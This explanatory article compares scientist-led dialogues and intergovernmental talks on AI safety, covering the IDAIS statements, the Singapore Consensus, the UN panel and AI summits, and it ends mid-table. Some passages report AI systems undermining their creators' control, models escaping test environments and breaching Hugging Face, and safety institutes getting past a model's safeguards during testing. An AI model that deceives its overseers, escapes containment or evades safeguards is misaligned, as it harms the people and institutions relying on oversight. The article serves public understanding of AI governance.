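# Scientific and intergovernmental channels for international cooperation on AI safety

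## Two kinds of channel: governments negotiating and scientists meeting

International cooperation on AI safety is work across borders to understand and reduce the harm that advanced artificial intelligence could cause through accidents, deliberate misuse, or loss of human control. Governments cooperate at summits, in the United Nations and in direct talks with each other. Scientists cooperate through their own meetings, joint research and reports that assess the evidence. The same people often take part in both channels, but officials and scientists have different kinds of authority, and those who want more cooperation disagree about which group should lead.

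A company in one country can release a system that people use, copy or abuse in every other, so no government can deal with the consequences alone. At the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments declared that "many risks arising from AI are inherently international in nature". *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) opens by quoting that line and adds that some safety methods may be worth sharing. If one state finds a reliable way to stop an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval, it may well want its rival to use the method too, as long as sharing it reveals no commercial or military secrets.

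Cooperation is difficult because AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China, which are strategic rivals. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to UN figures cited in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). An arrangement that left out either country would miss a good part of the problem.

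American and Chinese researchers cooperate much more than their governments do. Bucknall and colleagues found that scientists from these two countries work together more than those from any other pair, and that China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, although Americans working without foreign co-authors still produce most of the research. The two countries' presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023.

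Both channels were active in the autumn of 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported on 26 September that Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold official talks on AI, due to start by November. Less than three weeks later, about 400 researchers called for an international body to enforce safety standards (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026), something only governments could create.

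### Channels and tracks

In an intergovernmental channel, such as a summit, a UN negotiation or bilateral talks, officials speak for their states and can commit them. In a scientist-led exchange, researchers take part in a personal capacity and decide the content themselves. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the website of one series of these exchanges, lists Andrew Yao as a signatory of statements from its meetings in Oxford, Beijing and Venice. Yao works at Tsinghua University in Beijing and holds the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. His signatures did not commit the university or the Chinese government.

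A government-appointed scientific panel has features of both kinds of channel. States set it up or nominate its members, but the members' job is to judge the evidence independently. The United Nations created one for AI in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Assembly, a body of governments, appoints the panel's 40 members, but they serve "in their personal capacity".

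Diplomats have an older vocabulary for meetings of this sort. Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, coined the term "Track Two" in 1981 for unofficial contact between members of hostile groups or nations, and a numbered scale grew up around it. NTI's *Multi-Track Diplomacy Explained* gives the usual definitions (NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, is an American non-profit organisation):

- Track 1 is official diplomacy, in which governments talk directly to one another.
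- Track 1.5 brings officials and private experts into the same room, less formally. From 2004 to 2019 the China-U.S. Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue put serving officials and military officers together with retired ones and think-tank researchers.
- Track 2 is talk among private experts only. The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of Track 2 discussions, which later turned into official negotiations.

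Track 1 is the intergovernmental channel. Track 2 is broader than scientist-led exchange, since it also includes informal talks between other non-officials, such as retired ambassadors. The scale's bigger weakness is that it sorts meetings by the participants' job titles. The track number alone doesn't show whether an official is attending a Track 1.5 meeting in a private capacity, or whether a private expert has come with something close to instructions from a ministry.

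### Agreeing on a goal and working on it together

Either channel can produce two kinds of cooperation, which differ in how closely the parties work together. Bucknall and colleagues use "coordination" for parties that acknowledge shared views or agree to pursue common goals separately and in parallel, "collaboration" for parties that pursue shared goals jointly, and "cooperation" for both. They admit that scholars have not settled on these meanings, but the distinction is useful because a government can announce a great deal of coordination without doing any joint work with another country.

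Their example of coordination is the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, which ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union signed at the second AI summit. The full text is in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers reaffirmed a "shared intent" to guide the development and use of AI for good, but each government remained free to decide what that meant at home. China did not sign. The ministers also planned some collaboration, including common guidelines for safety testing, so such a statement can at least help governments prepare for joint work.

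As an example of collaboration, Bucknall and colleagues cite a joint test by the American and British AI safety institutes. The institutes tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, which they could access for a limited period before its release in October 2024. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, published by NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, describes the test. The institutes examined the model's biological and cyber abilities, its ability to develop software and AI, and the strength of its safeguards, and compared it with the same three earlier models.

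Even this was less of a joint effort than it sounds, because the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests". The Americans set the model 40 public cybersecurity challenges, of which it solved 32.5 per cent. The British used 47, most of them private, and reported that it solved 36 per cent of those at "apprentice" level. Only the Americans published results on biology. Still, both institutes got past the model's safeguards, the Americans with publicly known tricks and the British partly with tricks of their own, and two teams reaching the same result by different means is better evidence than either could have produced alone. Rivals will presumably want to be much more guarded with each other than these close allies were.

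### What an AI safety institute is

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced theirs in November 2023. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical organisations with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI systems and no regulatory powers. They can find that a model helps people build a weapon, but they cannot forbid the model's sale. Their main work is safety evaluations, which test how a model behaves and what it can do in areas such as cyberattack and chemical or biological misuse. They also do research, help write standards, and act as a go-between for governments, companies and scientists at home and abroad.

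In November 2024, AI safety institutes and similar offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The network named research, testing, guidance and inclusion as its priorities (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). It had no Chinese members.

The British body became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note on Ilott and Leung in *Our First Year*, and its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its membership stayed the same, and its members have continued to work on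 common testing methods, most recently at a meeting in Seoul described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. "AI safety institute" is still a convenient name for this type of body.

These institutes don't fit well into a division between officials and scientists, because their staff are engineers and researchers employed by the state.

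### Four points of control

It is more useful to ask who decides what than who attends. A government can steer a forum at four points of control: who takes part, what they are asked, what the text says, and how the result is used.

The best-known case of governments controlling a scientific text is the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) explains that scientists write the panel's long reports, but representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Controlling the question can be just as effective and attracts less notice. The UN General Assembly confined its AI panel to the non-military domain, so military risks were off the agenda before the panel had any members. Governments can also control how experts' work is used, and Chatham House's *Where scientists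 can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) warns that policymakers can "co-opt, re-frame or even blame" supposedly independent experts.

Politicisation here means using one or more points of control to serve a state's interest rather than the technical question. Control alone is not politicisation, since somebody has to draw up the guest list. A rule such as the Assembly's limit of two panel members from any one country may well improve the science by bringing in people who know different things.

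Telling the two kinds of channel apart is hard because it requires judging motives. When the Assembly appointed the UN panel in February 2026, the United States objected. According to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer, an American representative named Lovelace complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the members had been chosen and refused to cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that they were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies. Politics may have influenced the selection, the objection, or both. Better evidence of political influence would be a member whose qualifications do not explain the appointment, or a panel finding that the research does not support.

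It helps to sort the Seoul summit, the UN panel, and the private meeting of researchers in Venice by who holds each position.

| Point of control | Leaders' summit (Seoul) | UN scientific panel | Private dialogue (Venice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Host governments invite other governments | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Organisers invite researchers |
| Questions | Host governments set the agenda | General Assembly sets the scope, members choose within it | Organisers and researchers |
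| Text | Governments negotiate it | Members write it | Researchers agree and sign it |
| Use | Each government decides | Governments discuss it at the UN, then each decides | Each government decides |

The bottom row hardly varies because no forum gives scientists control over what a government does with the result. Scientists can keep governments from influencing the guest list, the agenda and the draft, but they can only try to make misuse of the result harder. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs of the UN panel tried to do this with its first report in July 2026 by declining to recommend policies, arguing that recommendations would politicise the panel's role as a supplier of evidence.

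The channels in the outer columns also mix governmental and non-governmental elements. The ministers at Seoul relied on an independent scientific report for their shared understanding of the risks. According to the announcement *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the hosts at Venice were two private bodies, the Safe AI Forum, then a project of the research organisation FAR.AI, and the Berggruen Institute. But states have some control even over private research contacts. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics who work with colleagues in a rival country typically have to check them against sanctions lists and consult export-control rules.

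Most forums combine the two kinds of channel by design. For the first edition of the international scientific report that came out of Bletchley, the British government set the procedures alone and gave the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, full editorial control. Pouget and colleagues write that representatives of thirty countries sat on an advisory panel and could comment and dissent, and that the Irish representative dissented, finding the tone "excessively negative". The arrangement continued for the February 2026 edition, for which 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, each nominated an adviser, while the experts kept full discretion over the content, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

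Singapore also mixes the two channels. Its government convenes researchers to agree on priorities for safety research, and the scientists supply most of the substance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI)* reports more than 100 participants from universities, companies and governments at the first meeting. The second meeting produced the institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), whose contributors came from Fudan University in Shanghai, the Chinese company Huawei and Japan's AI safety institute, among others. Companies further complicate the distinction between the two channels, because they hold much of the newest data on what their models can do, and neither governments nor academics can assess the models well without it.

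### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

- November 2023: Governments at Bletchley Park back an international scientific report on advanced AI.
- March 2024: Chinese and Western scientists meet in Beijing to discuss "red lines" for AI.
- May 2024: American and Chinese officials hold talks on AI in Geneva; ministers sign the Seoul statement.
- November 2024: AI safety institutes launch their international network in San Francisco.
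- April 2025: Singapore hosts its first scientific exchange on AI safety.
- August 2025: The UN General Assembly establishes its scientific panel on AI.
- February 2026: The panel's 40 members begin three-year terms, which Minkara, of the UN's Washington information centre, dates from 12 February.
- July 2026: The panel presents its first report to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva.
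- September 2026: The United States and China agree to open an official dialogue on AI.
- October 2026: About 400 researchers call for an international body to enforce safety standards.

### Four views

Some people want scientists to lead international cooperation on AI safety. Chatham House argues that exchanges among scientists can "depoliticize" the discussion in a way that talks between states cannot, though it concedes that scientific venues are also subject to political influence. Others would put negotiation between governments first, because only states can make binding commitments and enforce them. A more sceptical view is that rivalry shapes both channels, and that governments will protect their own interests whether they send diplomats or let scientists travel. There is also a case for government-appointed scientific panels, because states may accept findings they helped commission.

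The disagreement is about whether researchers from rival states can keep their governments from influencing the guest list, the agenda and the text, and, if they can, whether a non-binding document changes what those governments do. It is also about how far states can take part in writing a scientific report before the findings suffer, and whether a government will accept a measure that makes everyone safer if its rival gains more from it.

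## The case for letting scientists lead

Chatham House made the argument for scientists in July 2024, four months after Chinese and Western researchers had met in Beijing. Step by step, it goes like this:

1. Governments disagree about what "safe" means. China defines AI risks partly in terms of sovereignty, social stability and national security. Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU start from rights and democratic values, and even they differ over how to grade a risk and what to demand of developers.
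2. Officials bring these differences to the table, so talks between states become political even when everyone wants the same outcome.
3. Scientists share standards of evidence that do not depend on nationality.
4. They are used to admitting uncertainty and taking criticism, while politicians are under pressure to sound sure of themselves.
5. They speak for themselves, so they can keep meeting when their governments have fallen out.

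If this is right, exchanges among scientists can make a dispute somewhat less political. They may also bring in countries and disciplines that summits leave out.

The claim is only that scientists do better than diplomats. Chatham House concedes that politics influences scientific venues too, citing proposals for digital technical standards, and that some scientists bring political bias to their work. It also accepts that scientific exchanges will matter only if their findings inform policy.

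Chatham House's examples support its argument less than they seem to. Governments approve the IPCC's summary and commissioned the international scientific report on AI, so both are closer to the work of government-appointed panels than to cooperation that scientists organize themselves. The Beijing meeting is a better example, but it had taken place only four months before Chatham House cited it.

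In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels argues that corporate money and national security fears have put AI in the hands of "the most ambitious and least cautious". He thinks only "disinterested scientists" who know the technology from the inside can counter this, as he believes the Pugwash conferences did with nuclear weapons. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting he was praising. The group is also hard to call "disinterested", since its signatories have included the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and a researcher at Anthropic.

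### When experts change what a state wants

The best-known explanation of why agreement among scientists would lead a government to change course comes from the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a special issue of *International Organization*. Haas described epistemic communities, which are networks of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Their members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, criteria for valid knowledge, and a policy project to which they apply their skills.

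A government facing a new technical problem, such as damage to the ozone layer, may not know which policy would serve its interests. It asks experts, who explain the causes and the probable effects of different policies. Officials use this advice to decide what they want, and may go on to persuade other governments. If the experts become established in ministries and international secretariats, their view becomes routine there, and cooperation can outlast the balance of power that first produced it.

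Experts can influence policy only under certain conditions. Officials must recognize how little they understand, which often takes a crisis, though a startling scientific report can itself be the crisis. The experts must agree, because when the evidence is ambiguous and they split into factions, the outcome tends to depend on politics. They also need a way into the bureaucracy. Even then, Haas wrote, their influence "remains conditioned and bounded by international and national structural realities". In the special issue, John Ikenberry's study of the Anglo-American economic settlement after the Second World War found that experts could reach agreement only in areas far removed from political disputes.

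Haas also left open why leaders listen to scientists. Organisation theorists expect officials to defer to anyone who offers credible technical advice. Others expect leaders to take only advice that helps them do what they already wanted. A government may repeat scientists' language for either reason.

This theory offers awkward support for Chatham House's argument, because Haas's experts want a particular policy and succeed by getting inside government, while the hope of depoliticising a dispute depends on scientists keeping some distance from government. Haas also warned that a shared faith in the scientific method does not protect scientists from pressure by the institutions they work in. Anyone who wants scientists to lead has to decide how much independence scientists should give up for access to government.

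### Five dialogues, from Oxford to London

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is the nearest thing to an epistemic community that includes both Chinese and American experts on AI safety. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao started the series with Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu who now works at Tsinghua University. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the fifth.

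| Meeting | Organisers | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang | A third of AI research spending for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Safe AI Forum | Five red lines for AI systems |
| Venice, September 2024 | Safe AI Forum, Berggruen Institute | Emergency planning, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Safety checks by developers, verifiable red lines, systems safe by design |
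| London, April 2026 | Safe AI Forum, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The first statement had 19 signatories and the Shanghai statement had 32. Six people signed all of the first four statements: Bengio, Yao, Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, and two men who run organisations behind the series, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI and Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum. Other signatories have included Geoffrey Hinton, who holds a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize; Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance; and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

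The Beijing text is the one that later meetings built on. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories proposed that no AI system should:

- be capable of replicating or upgrading itself unless people have expressly agreed and taken part;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
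- be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it could or would cross any of the other lines.

Most of these lines concern what a system can do, so a model could cross one before harming anyone. To enforce them, the signatories wanted governments to register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. A country whose regulations failed an international audit would lose access to global markets.

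Six months later the Venice meeting took up enforcement, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), contains three proposals:

- **Emergency preparedness.** National safety authorities would meet in an international body and agree on model registration, incident reporting, contingency plans and "tripwires", meaning warning signs that trigger a response.
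- **Safety assurance.** The developer of a sufficiently capable model would have to present a safety case, a reasoned demonstration that the system is safe, before releasing it. Independent auditors would check the case, and monitoring would continue after release.
- **Independent research on safety and verification.** Governments and philanthropists would pay for methods that let a state check what a developer, and eventually another state, claims about its AI.

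The signatories also asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over AI capabilities. This is close to what Chatham House means by depoliticising, except that the scientists asked governments to do it.

The Shanghai meeting focused on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend, and especially on the risk that such a system would deceive them. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based safety organisation whose chief executive signed the Shanghai statement, notes that earlier IDAIS texts described most of the danger as a future one. The Shanghai signatories wrote that some systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts".

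The London signatories focused on people who might misuse AI. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces their statement in English and Chinese. The signatories expected non-state actors "with minimal capacity" to gain some of the cyberattack capabilities that only states had possessed within a year, and biological misuse to follow more slowly. They wanted a legal compact, rather than voluntary promises, under which dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger testing and delay a model's release. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate.

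This is an easier subject for rivals than most because criminals and terrorists threaten both countries. Much of what the signatories proposed was also coordination rather than collaboration. For instance, each leading AI power would build its own capacity to test models for dangerous abilities.

The IDAIS series is good evidence that scientists can keep meeting when relations between their governments are poor, though not that anybody acted on the results. IDAIS meetings took place in Venice, Shanghai and London between the official American-Chinese talks in Geneva in May 2024 and the agreement to open a new dialogue in September 2026.

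### What governments and companies did with the statements

The signatories' oldest request is also the easiest to check. At their first meeting, they called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion, according to the Chinese text in the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They repeated the figure in Beijing. No government or leading developer is known to have adopted it. The target also varies within the series. The Venice text that Gardels printed sets a third of AI research and development as the eventual goal for new safety funds, while the version in the AGORA archive of AI policy documents has only "a significant fraction".

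The scientists have had much better access in China than in the United States. In Beijing they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but that is the organisers' description, and officials can express enthusiasm without committing to anything. After the Shanghai dialogue the scientists again briefed senior officials and technology executives. Around the same time Hinton met a vice-minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, the Shanghai party secretary and a member of the Politburo. Concordia AI thinks it likely that Hinton raised the loss of human control, but the official summaries do not specify which risks they discussed. IDAIS's accounts of the first four meetings mention no serving American official.

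The clearest sign that anyone used the ideas comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research centre that co-hosted the 2025 dialogue. That week, it and Concordia AI published a risk-management framework for developers with red lines and early-warning indicators. The framework covers self-replication, strategic deception, cyberattack, biological and chemical risks, and AI research that escapes human control, so it overlaps heavily with the Beijing list. An accompanying technical report describes tests of 18 leading models against these limits. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, had already proposed red lines and yellow warning lines in July 2024, after the Beijing dialogue and before the Venice one.

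This looks like what Haas described, with members of a network taking its ideas back to their own institutions. But the framework is guidance that developers are free to ignore. It's also hard to tell whether the dialogues gave the laboratory its ideas or gave people who already held them a place to meet.

Evidence about Chinese companies is more limited. By July 2025, 22 of them had signed voluntary safety commitments, up from 17 the previous December. A state-affiliated institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), promotes the commitments, and two of its staff signed the Shanghai statement. The revised commitments include a promise to take part in global dialogues on AI safety, but they do not define the frontier risks they refer to. Concordia AI also found the companies' accounts of their own practices rather generic.

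China's leaders now talk about human control of AI, which could be a sign that scientists have influenced them. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the American non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects such remarks, including Premier Li Qiang's call in July 2025 for a global governance framework "as soon as possible". Li spoke the day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, but Concordia AI found his main messages very similar to those of a speech he had given a year earlier.

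President Xi Jinping went further in July 2026, when he made his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI, according to the *Forum* of DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. The *Forum*'s expert contributors doubted that he meant the same thing by this as safety researchers do. An essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal suggested a broader idea of human control, which included preserving human judgement and power. Leaders may have learned from the scientists, or they may have adopted a phrase that suited them.

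Meanwhile, AI systems have moved towards the red lines. The Shanghai signatories described systems that undermine their creators' attempts to control them, which is close to the fifth red line. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that someone used its model for a largely automated set of cyberattacks in 2025. They also write that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces investment in safety. The dialogues deserve some credit for putting red lines on the agenda, at least in China, but there is little sign so far that the lines have restrained anyone.

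### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's exchange has a government host and covers only technical problems, not policy research. For the 2025 edition, a committee of eight experts drafted a text, sent it to every participant and revised it over several rounds to capture "points of broad consensus" (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). The organisers used much the same method in 2026.

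The timing of the first exchange helped. The physicist Max Tegmark told Euronews (2025) that an AI summit in Paris that February had left the impression "that people don't agree about AI safety", and that Singapore's government was clever to show that they did agree.

| | April 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | More than 100 | More than 100 |
| Countries | 11 | 13 |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same, plus societal resilience |
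| Companion report | None | Ten principles for managing AI agents |
| Chinese companies | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |
| Large Western developers | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| State bodies from elsewhere | Include British, French, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office | Include British, Japanese and South Korean AI safety institutes, the EU AI Office, India's IT ministry and CAICT |
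| US public bodies | New York City's technology office | None |

The biggest change is the arrival of Chinese companies. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities, research institutes and non-profits. A year later they included employees of ByteDance and Alibaba, listed alongside people from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek and Moonshot are still absent. Both are among the best-known Chinese developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and the contributors made the safety of such models a priority.

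No US government body is on the 2026 list. Euronews counted the United States among the countries represented in 2025, but the only American public body that contributed that year was the New York City office. American companies, universities and think tanks took part both times, so the exchange has included Chinese and American experts but not the US federal government. On Haas's account, this is a serious weakness, because the experts need officials in both governments who will listen to them.

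Societal resilience, the fourth research area, means preparing society for AI failures and misuse, for example by reporting incidents and repairing vulnerable software quickly. In 2025 it was a subsection of the section on control, but the contributors made it a separate area because misuse and malfunctions had grown and prevention alone was not enough. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026), a page from the Singaporean agency that organised the event, lists AI-generated sexual content, scams and cyberattacks among the reasons for an update.

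The companion report deals with AI agents, systems that can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Its ten principles include giving an agent no more access than its task requires ("least privilege") and ensuring that people can trace its actions and interrupt it. The report draws on practices at leading developers and on rules in the United States, China, Singapore and the EU. It extends the exchange from what to study to what companies should do now. Bengio and colleagues admit that the evidence behind the principles is uneven, and that groups of agents working together are still largely a research problem.

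It is too early to see much effect. At the 2026 meeting, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo welcomed "offers of funding" for the priority projects but gave no amounts (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026). She also said that the UN Development Programme was helping to connect the discussions with the UN's Global Dialogue. IMDA officials had earlier described the Consensus as a shared research roadmap and a common language for governments (*Strengthening global AI Safety*).

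Singapore has its own reasons for doing this. It is trying to become a trusted centre for AI, and Teo called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". Its officials sit on the steering committee and staff the secretariat, so the state influences who is invited, which questions are discussed and what the text says. That isn't politicisation in itself, and a small country whose appeal depends on trust has good reason to want the science done well.

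### Who signs, and what they leave out

People who dismiss fears of runaway AI are unlikely to sign statements about it. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has long dismissed such fears, signed none of the first four IDAIS statements. The Singapore and IDAIS series also involve many of the same people. Six of the eight members of Singapore's 2025 planning committee had signed at least one IDAIS statement, as had eight of the 14 on the 2026 steering committee. When the two series reach similar conclusions, it is partly because the same scientists took part in both, so the agreement is not fully independent.

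That would invalidate an opinion poll, but the signatories' statements serve a different purpose. They show that senior scientists on both sides of a rivalry see the same danger, and for this the signatories' standing matters more than their number. A Chinese official who suspects that talk of losing control of AI is a Western ploy to slow China down can ask Andrew Yao about the danger. This argument is limited because, in Haas's account, experts lose influence when they disagree, and a leader who would rather do nothing can cite LeCun's dissent.

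Another problem with agreed texts is that the easiest way to get everyone to sign is to leave out whatever they disagree about. Futurism, an American technology news site, called the Venice statement "relatively vague" about the risks themselves, which is a little unfair because the signatories referred back to the red lines they had drawn in Beijing. Better evidence is that none of the Beijing, Venice and London texts mentions American export controls on advanced chips, one of the most divisive issues between the United States and China. The London signatories wanted to keep state-level cyberattack capabilities away from criminals and terrorists, but did not ask states to limit their own. The organisers in Singapore avoid many disputes by ruling policy research out of scope.

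Defenders can answer that Chinese and American scientists will sign a joint statement only if it leaves some things out, and that experts who fight over export controls in public would soon lose the unity that makes officials listen. This is convincing as long as what remains is worth having, and in the IDAIS texts it often is. They include a proposal to shut countries out of global markets when their AI rules fail an international audit, which no summit has agreed to. The London signatories also took a risk with their forecast about cyberattacks, which could turn out to be wrong by April 2027.

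## The case for negotiation between governments

The case for putting negotiation between governments first starts with legal authority. Only governments can do most of what the scientists asked for in Beijing, Venice and London. Professors can propose a register of the largest models, for example, but they cannot make a developer sign up to it.

A state can pass a law that applies to every developer in its territory, including those that would never sign a voluntary pledge. It can fine a company that breaks the law or take its product off the market.

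Governments also decide who may inspect AI models and laboratories. In October 2026, Reuters reported, the Trump administration lifted a block on American laboratories giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety testing. The institute already had the engineers, but early access depended on a decision in Washington. Inspecting a rival country's laboratories would depend even more on government decisions.

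Secrecy is another reason for governments to negotiate. Testing whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent or attack a power grid may require classified knowledge, and the results may be too dangerous to publish. Officials can share such results with their counterparts abroad, but a scientist who did so in a personal capacity could be committing a crime. A US executive order of June 2026, described by Tanner and colleagues, classifies even the process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models".

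Governments also represent, well or badly, people whom no scientist represents. Rein Tammsaar, an Estonian ambassador who co-chairs the UN's talks on AI, told UN News that developing countries fear falling so far behind that they never catch up (reprinted in Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*, 2026). Organisers of scientific dialogues choose participants for their expertise, and people in Malawi or Peru have no say in the choice.

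### The scientists who want governments to act

Many scientists accept this argument. According to the University of Oxford, a group of leading AI researchers wrote in 2024 that governments must be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to halt it if worrying abilities appear. One of them, the Oxford engineer Philip Torr, said it was time to go "from vague proposals to concrete commitments".

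In September 2025 more than 200 political leaders, Nobel laureates and other experts called for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, according to Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025). eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* describes the route they suggested, which uses both channels. Nations would draft the lines, scientists would publish standards for checking them, global forums would endorse them, and states would eventually negotiate a binding treaty. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached such an agreement.

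A newer appeal came on 13 October 2026, after a summer in which AI models had broken out of the closed environments where companies were testing them and got into other organisations' systems. In the first of these cases to become public, an OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The scientists' response, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), has 420 signatories and makes three recommendations:

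- Organisations that develop, deploy or test models capable of cyberattacks should contain them much more securely, and at first should disconnect them from the internet by default.
- An international body should standardise the best methods of alignment and containment for models that do need outside access, and should record containment failures.
- Organisations must report security incidents of this kind to the body, which would eventually make them public.

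Reuters counted 34 countries among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Haixin Duan of Tsinghua University signed. CNN Chile's *Más de 410 científicos de una treintena de países exigen un organismo* (2026) also lists Stuart Russell as a signatory. David Lie of the University of Toronto said that the drafters had first talked to people in both AI and computer security. Nearly 70 signatories are Canadian, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (2026), an article on the technology site BetaKit.

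The 2026 signatories asked for a weaker body than the one in the Reuters headline, which would "enforce" safety standards. They did not ask for inspectors or penalties, though the scientists in Venice had suggested penalties two years earlier, in the text that Gardels printed. They wanted the body set up "in consultation with governments", which leaves open whether governments would found it. But they also wrote that organisations "must" report their failures, and only a government can make that a legal duty.

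Yann LeCun did not sign this letter either. He has argued that the incidents mostly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk from AI. The signatories partly agree, writing that one could see the escapes as an "irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". But a register of failures would be useful on either view, just as aviation authorities can usefully investigate crashes without assessing existential risk.

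Officials were already divided over what to do. A month before the letter, six American companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, had signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures with no formal means of enforcement. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models and handle incident reports.

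### Four summits, from safety to impact

Governments have done much of their negotiating about AI safety at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park. None of the main texts from the first three summits is legally binding.

| Text | Who backed it | United States | China | Main promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Study the risks together and make national policies |
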